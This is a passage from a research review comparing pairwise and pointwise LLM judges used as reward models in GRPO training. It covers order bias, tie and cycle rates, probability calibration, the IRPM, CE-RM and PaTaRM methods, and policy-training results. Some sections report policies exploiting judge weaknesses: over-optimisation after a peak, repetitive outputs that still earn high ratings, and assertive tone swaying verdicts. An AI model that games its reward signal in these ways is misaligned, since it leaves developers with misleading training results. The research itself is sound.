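Xu and colleagues found that reordering the descriptions changed which reply ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, so subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, may not remove this bias. The order of criteria within a rubric also affected scores.

Averaging over different lists brought strongly biased judges closer to human ratings, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Among judges that improved, three lists gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. The extra calls made little difference for judges that started with little bias.

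### Ties and cycles

Judges may rarely declare ties even when they are allowed to. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, the judges did so on at most 7.3% of pairs, although every pair should have been a tie. Shopee's judge learned to recognise ties from thousands of tied pairs, so judges may declare too few ties because of their training rather than because of how the option works.

Allowing ties can also reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 74.2% of RewardBench pairs when Wang and colleagues offered it two verdicts, 73.2% when they added a tie, and 70.0% with five levels from much better to much worse. They averaged over the judge's probabilities in all three cases, so the loss doesn't come simply from the judge declaring more ties. A small judge might therefore pick the wrong winner more often when given several levels, like those in StepFun's audio model.

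Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges for cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They used model replies from the UltraFeedback dataset and varied the order of presentation. Llama 3 8B produced cycles in 10.8% of samples and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%. Picking the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Even the lower rate matters for systems that compare every pair in a group. Eight replies form 56 sets of three, so a rate of 7.6% per set would mean about four contradictions per group. Samples from the same policy are probably harder to tell apart than UltraFeedback's replies, which would make contradictions more common and leave more for *RRC*'s cycle repair to fix.

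Showing the judge three replies at once creates a different inconsistency, in which the third reply can change how the judge orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had the judge rank replies A and B alongside a third reply, then replaced the third. With the 70B judge, this reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases when A and B came first in the prompt, and in 13.5% when the third reply came first.

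### How much to trust a stated probability

Step 3.5 Flash turns its judge's confidence into a win rate, so the reward is only as accurate as that confidence. Landesberg tested two ways to get a probability that one reply is better than another, either asking the judge for the probability directly or having it answer with a letter and reading the probability it assigned to that letter. The table groups 490 pairs by the judge's probability and shows how often the reply won according to the reference.

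| Range | Probability when asked | Actual win rate | Letter probability | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average error was 0.12 when Landesberg asked the judge for a probability and 0.27 for the letter probabilities. The letter probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. When they averaged 0.98, the reply won only 61% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.98 implies a lead of 3.9 points, but a win rate of 61% implies only 0.45. A reward based on Bradley-Terry scores would therefore overstate the reply's lead almost ninefold.

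Asking the judge directly for a probability is clearly better, but its answers were still unreliable in the middle of the scale. Replies it gave a probability of about 0.69 won less often than those it gave about 0.43. With 490 pairs in total, that reversal could be chance. Unlike StepFun's judge, this one also had no special training in stating probabilities.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement between a judge's scores and its comparisons comes from coarse scores. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores are 86 for reply A, 83 for reply B, and 87 for a rewrite of A that sounds more assertive. If the judge rounds to the nearest five, all three replies get 85. In direct comparisons, it correctly prefers A to B, but it also prefers the assertive rewrite to A, which is a mistake if the advice is the same. If its unrounded scores also vary by a point or two each time,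 the second verdict will flip often and the first less often.

Landesberg's result with close pairs, the many ties in Tripathi and colleagues' test, and the unstable verdicts Yagubyan found all fit this account, in which comparison reveals small differences, relevant or not, and coarse scores hide them.

Coarseness can't explain everything, because rounding can turn a win into a tie but can't reverse the order of two replies. When Tripathi and colleagues made a faulty reply more assertive, scores often ranked the pair correctly while comparisons got it wrong. Seeing the replies together must have given tone more weight in the verdict, as Jeong and colleagues' argument predicts. The smaller judges in Wang and colleagues' tests also made better use of one reply than of two. Comparison therefore changes what influences a judge's verdict as well as how finely the judge measures.

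A judge's accuracy is how often it prefers the better reply, its repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict again, and its resistance to manipulation is how little an irrelevant change affects its verdict. A judge can have some of these properties without the others. One that gives every reply 85 is perfectly repeatable and can't be manipulated, but is useless for training. A judge that always picks the longer reply is just as repeatable but very easy to manipulate.

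These faults would affect a policy differently. If a judge prefers A to B in 86% of repeated comparisons, random errors will weaken the training signal, but the average reward will still favour A. A consistent preference for assertive replies would push every update towards assertiveness. A modest loss of repeatability may therefore be less harmful than a bias that the policy can learn to exploit. None of these six studies trained a policy to test this, and evidence covered later shows that even a judge's accuracy is an uncertain guide to training results.

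### Dialogue, speech and rubrics

These experiments only partly resemble the judgments that a dialogue reward model has to make. Tripathi and colleagues used only the first-turn replies from MT-Bench's two-turn conversations. Landesberg's prompts presented each pair as answers to a single user question. Xu and colleagues included MT-Bench but tested only absolute scoring on it. None of the six experiments compares the two formats on a request like Sam's, where the judge has to account for an instruction from three turns earlier.

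Tripathi and colleagues' formatting experiment comes closest to testing a rubric. The judge received three explicit requirements, with instructions to check them one by one, both when scoring and when comparing, and its comparisons still favoured the more assertive reply. The same could happen in Step-Audio-R1.5, where a single verdict has to cover both the rubric and the reference response. But the judge gave only an overall preference, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate verdict on each criterion, as in OpenRS, would have helped. Xu and colleagues used detailed descriptions of each score, which are also a kind of rubric, but not a list of requirements written for one prompt.

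All six studies used text. If naturalness and prosody are as hard to score on an absolute scale as StepFun believes, comparison could help more with speech than with text. Comparison could also lead the judge to give more weight to a pleasant or confident voice, which has little to do with the quality of the reply. To measure both effects, researchers could have a judge score and compare the same recordings, then repeat the test with only the speaker's delivery changed.

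## IRPM, CE-RM and PaTaRM: learning from comparisons, scoring alone

Preference pairs are easier to collect than reliable scores, so most judges learn from pairs. But GRPO needs one number per reply, and computing it from comparisons can take dozens of judge calls per prompt. InstructGPT's scalar reward model avoided this problem by learning from pairs and scoring each reply alone. IRPM, CE-RM and PaTaRM apply the same idea to judges that write out their reasoning.

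The Bradley-Terry loss trains a scalar model by adjusting its continuous score up or down. It doesn't apply directly to a generative judge, whose score is sampled text and can vary between attempts. All three methods therefore train the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it scores the preferred reply above the rejected one.

### How IRPM trains a judge

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM* (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling), start with a prompt and two replies, one of which people preferred. The judge reads the preferred reply by itself and writes several critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. It then does the same for the rejected reply. The algorithm compares the two groups of scores:

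reward for evaluating the preferred reply = +1 if score > (rejected reply's average + δ), otherwise −1

reward for evaluating the rejected reply = +1 if score < (preferred reply's average − δ), otherwise −1

The margin δ is 0 if annotators called the preferred reply "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". The team dropped pairs with weaker preferences, leaving about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. GRPO then calculates advantages separately for each reply's evaluations.

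Suppose people preferred Sam's warm reply A to the cold reply B, and the judge scores each reply three times. A's scores average 6.67 and B's average 6.

| Reply | Score | Reward, δ = 0 | Advantage | Reward, δ = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1 | +0.71 | +1 | +1.41 |
| A | 7 | +1 | +0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| A | 5 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | −0.71 |
| B | 7 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | −0.71 |
| B | 6 | +1 | +0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
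| B | 5 | +1 | +0.71 | +1 | +1.41 |

With δ = 0, training discourages the critique that gave A only 5 and the one that gave B 7, perhaps because it overlooked B's coldness. This doesn't require a reference score for A.

A more literal translation of Bradley-Terry would reward each of A's evaluations with the average of σ(A's score − B's score) over all of B's evaluations. When Song and colleagues tried this, training collapsed. Suppose the judge already gives A scores of 8, 9 and 10, and B scores of 2, 3 and 4. The first rule gives all six evaluations a reward of +1, so every advantage is zero and the scores don't change. The second rule gives A's evaluations rewards of 0.991, 0.997 and 0.999, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. Training therefore keeps pushing A's scores towards 10, although the judge already scores A above B.

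The written critique helps too. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 74.0% to 71.6%.

### Criteria in CE-RM and PaTaRM

IRPM's prompt lists the same six dimensions for every request, from accuracy to safety, and none of them covers tone. A judge that writes its own criteria could add warmth as a criterion when scoring replies to Sam. But if it writes new criteria for each reply without seeing the others, it may judge reply C on comfort and reply A on brevity, and give both high scores.

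In *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes criteria from the user's request alone and then applies them to every reply. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, shared criteria beat criteria written separately for each reply by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two replies per request, 1.0 on one with four and 1.5 on one with six. The team concludes that sharing matters more as the number of replies grows, though the three benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty.

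This may be compatible with OpenRS, although the two seem to conflict. OpenRS lost accuracy when its judge wrote criteria from the prompt alone instead of after reading both replies, but the two replies shared the same criteria in either case. Seeing the replies may help a judge choose criteria, as long as it applies the same criteria to every reply.

CE-RM's training rewards the judge for its criteria as well as its scores. For each preference pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria, then scores each reply twice under each set. Comparing each of the preferred reply's two scores with each of the rejected reply's gives four comparisons per set, and the set's reward is the share in which the preferred reply scores higher. Each evaluation's reward is the share of the other reply's two scores, under the same criteria, that its own score correctly exceeds, or correctly falls below if it is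 evaluating the rejected reply.

Suppose one set of criteria covers only Sam's length limit and his name. A and B satisfy both criteria, so the judge gives a 9 in all four evaluations, and the set gets a reward of 0. A second set adds "responds to his disappointment". The judge now gives A 9 and 8.5, and B 6 and 7, so this set gets a reward of 1. Training makes the judge more likely to include a criterion about warmth when it has read only Sam's message.

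Trying several sets of criteria seems to improve accuracy. Four sets with two evaluations per reply averaged 77.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, while three sets with three evaluations averaged 75.3% despite using slightly more samples. A single set with four evaluations averaged 72.7%, but that run used fewer samples and had no second set for GRPO to compare with the first.

*PaTaRM* (Preference-aware Task-adaptive Reward Model; Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed criteria for each type of task with criteria that the judge generates for each prompt and reply. Hu and colleagues' objection applies to the generated criteria because they can differ between replies. The generated criteria also added little on average. Peak accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with fixed criteria alone, 81.2% with generated criteria alone and 81.4% with both.

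PaTaRM's reward closely resembles IRPM's. An evaluation gets a reward of 0 if its score falls on the wrong side of the other reply's average score, 1.2 if it is on the right side by up to 2 points, and 1.4 if the margin is larger. When Jian and colleagues replaced this with a flat reward of 1.3, the 8B judge's accuracy collapsed late in training. They attribute the collapse to rewarding tiny and clear margins equally.

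That can't be the whole explanation. GRPO's normalisation makes rewards of 0 and 1.3 equivalent to −1 and +1, which is IRPM's rule with δ = 0. An IRPM judge trained without the adaptive margin still reached 72.9%. PaTaRM also fine-tunes its judge before reinforcement learning and has it write criteria for each reply, and either step may have contributed to the collapse.

### Accuracy against pairwise judges

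The fairest tests start both kinds of judge from the same base model, or use one trained judge in both formats. The IRPM rows below show average scores across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The PaTaRM rows show RewardBench scores.

| Test | Held fixed | Comparing | Scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPM, 32B | Base model and training pairs | 77.7 | 77.1 |
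| IRPM, 8B | Base model and 4 evaluations per training pair | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| IRPM, 8B | Base model and 8 evaluations per training pair | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| IRPM, 8B | Base model and 16 evaluations per training pair | 75.1 | 73.7 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | The trained judge | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | The trained judge | 89.7 | 87.2 |

Comparing responses was more accurate than scoring each one alone in every row, but by at most 2.7 points. This held even for PaTaRM's judges, which had trained only on scoring. The first row combines opposite results, with the pairwise judge ahead by 4.7 points on RM-Bench and IRPM ahead by 3.5 on JudgeBench.

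Averaging several scores per reply narrows the gap with pairwise judges. With eight evaluations per reply, the 32B IRPM judge's accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best pairwise judge in the comparison. The tie rate fell from 8.2% to 0.47%. Since ties counted as half right, breaking them could account for less than 4 points of the 4.2-point gain, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong verdicts.

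CE-RM has no pairwise counterpart built from the same base model. On the four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues report for both pointwise and pairwise judges, the 4-billion-parameter CE-RM averages 78.1%. RRM-32B, a pairwise judge eight times larger, averages 79.3%, and J1-Llama-70B averages 77.2%. CE-RM's result is impressive for a model of its size trained on 5,700 pairs, but it also started from a newer base model and was trained on example evaluations by the much stronger Qwen3-Max.

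### Judging cost and policy training

For eight replies, IRPM and PaTaRM need eight judge calls. CE-RM needs nine, because it uses one extra call to write the criteria. Comparing every pair would take 28 calls.

Song and colleagues measured the cost against RM-R1, another pairwise judge, and a scalar model, using the same base model, judge-training data and hardware.

| Judge | Judge training | Policy training | Total | Judging time per step |
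|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM saves more compute during policy training than its extra judge training uses, and the savings grow if a developer trains several policies with the same judge. It makes fewer judge calls than methods that compare each reply with several others, but no fewer than StepFun's method, which compares each reply with a single reference and also takes eight calls.

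The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning questions, changing only the reward model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with IRPM, which beat both RRM and a scalar model. Averaging four IRPM scores per reply raised it to 56.6%, above RM-R1 at the same computing budget. MMLU-Pro answers can be checked against a key, but the test doesn't measure conversational ability. The benchmark versions of RRM and RM-R1 were also trained on different, larger datasets than IRPM, so the judgment format may not explain the difference.

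PaTaRM's policy tests are closer to Sam's length limit. On IFEval, where programs check whether replies follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.1 before training, 46.7 after training with a scalar model and 49.2 after training with PaTaRM. On InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, the scores were 66.7, 78.7 and 84.3. Qwen3-14B gained only 2 to 3 points on each test. Jian and colleagues did not train a policy with a pairwise judge, so these results compare PaTaRM only with a scalar model built on a different base model.

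Hu and colleagues also report consistently better policies when they used CE-RM with GRPO. They argue that judges with high benchmark scores often do worse than expected in training partly because most of them compare pairs of responses.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* finds large differences among judges that all compare pairs, which suggests that the format can't fully explain that disappointment. Its experiments train policies to write stories, using two kinds of judge. One outputs only a letter and was trained to imitate correct verdicts. The other reasons before giving its verdict and was trained with GRPO.

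A 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on votes for Reddit stories, labeled the judges' training data and later rated the policies. The policies learned through direct preference optimization, with the judge choosing between two new stories from the policy each time.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the letter-only judges on fixed story pairs at every size. But the policy trained with the letter-only judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The difference averaged 126 Elo points across all eight, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five.

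A more accurate version of the same judge didn't always train a better policy either. A 4B reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but the version saved at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one.

Many policies also peaked before training ended, then lost an average of 60 rating points with letter-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. With a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked around step 130 and a 4B policy around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their peaks at the end, around step 460. This pattern fits over-optimisation, with more capable policies exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

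A policy can earn high ratings even when its outputs are repetitive. At the peak of one letter-only run, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line. In dialogue, a policy might begin every sympathetic reply with "I'm so sorry". A judge that sees only one or two replies at a time can't detect repetition across conversations, whether it scores replies or compares them.

Accuracy still matters. Trained judges led to higher peak ratings than untrained ones, and with a 4B policy, replacing a 4B letter-only judge with a 14B one raised the average of the five best ratings from 1467 to 1630.

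The advantage of letter-only judges is less well supported. They differed from the reasoning judges in training method as well as output, and the evaluator was also a letter-only model from the same family. When a different model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the letter-only policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

### One judge, three reward formats

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the reward formats more directly in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Every run used the same untrained Qwen3 235B judge, eight samples per prompt and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

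The judge rated the reply from 1 to 10 without a rubric, rated it from 1 to 10 with a rubric written by DeepSeek-V3.2, or judged whether it beat a reply by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then judged the trained policies on five benchmarks of chat, instruction following and writing. The last two columns show Llama's win rates on one of them, AlpacaEval 2.

| Training reward | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen3 8B, average | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, adjusted for length |
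|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| Plain rating | 35.8 | 63.0 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| Comparison with reference | 39.9 | 67.0 | 45.5 | 43.2 |
| Rating with rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 | 42.2 | 36.1 |

Comparisons and rubric ratings scored within 0.2 points of each other, and both beat plain ratings by about 4 points. Llama's adjusted win rate was much higher with comparisons, which suggests that the rubric encouraged longer replies. Qwen3 showed no such difference.

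The 4-point gap can't be attributed to comparing alone, because the pairwise judge saw GPT-4o's answer while the rating judge saw only the reply. Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment showed that a reference answer also helps a rating judge. A further run that gave the rating judge GPT-4o's answer would separate the effect of the reference from that of comparing. Using GPT-4o for the final evaluation may also have favoured policies trained to beat its answers.

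Huang and colleagues' GOLF keeps the pairwise reward but also uses the judge's written criticism. The policy receives its failed replies with the critiques and generates improved versions. When fewer than one in eight ordinary replies succeeds, a successful revision replaces one of the failures in the group. This gives GRPO a difference in reward to train on even when every ordinary reply loses to the reference.

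GOLF raised Llama's average to 50.2 and Qwen3's to 69.3. Llama's average includes a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 69.7, which is suspiciously far above the unadjusted 53.4. Without that score, GOLF still beats ordinary comparisons by 7 points on Llama, more than the difference between any two of the three reward formats.

### Why the training results disagree

The experiments that trained policies with both formats disagree about which works better, but they held different things fixed.

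| Policy experiment | Same judge model and training? | Judge calls | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, rubric rating against comparison | Yes | Equal | Neither |
| OpenRS | Yes | About twice as many for comparison | Comparison |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Yes | 28 comparisons or 8 scores per criterion for eight replies | Comparison |
| Song and colleagues, IRPM against RRM | No | 32 comparisons or 8 scores for eight replies | Scoring |

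OpenRS and Motwani et al. used scoring judges with no special training, whereas IRPM trained its judge to give different scores to better and worse replies. This training raised the 8B model's average scoring accuracy from 69.0% to 74.9%, so results from untrained judges may understate how accurately a judge can score replies one at a time.

The number of judgments behind each reward also matters. In the fiction experiment, as in *RRC*, each reward from comparisons drew on several opponents, while each absolute score came from a single judgment. Repeated scoring can help in the same way, as when IRPM rose from 54.0% to 56.6% with four evaluations. A test at equal compute would therefore give each reply several scores in one condition and several comparisons in the other.

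The task may also matter, since the advantage Motwani and colleagues found for comparing responses nearly disappeared on medical conversations. IRPM's policy tests had definite answers, which should make separate scoring even easier.
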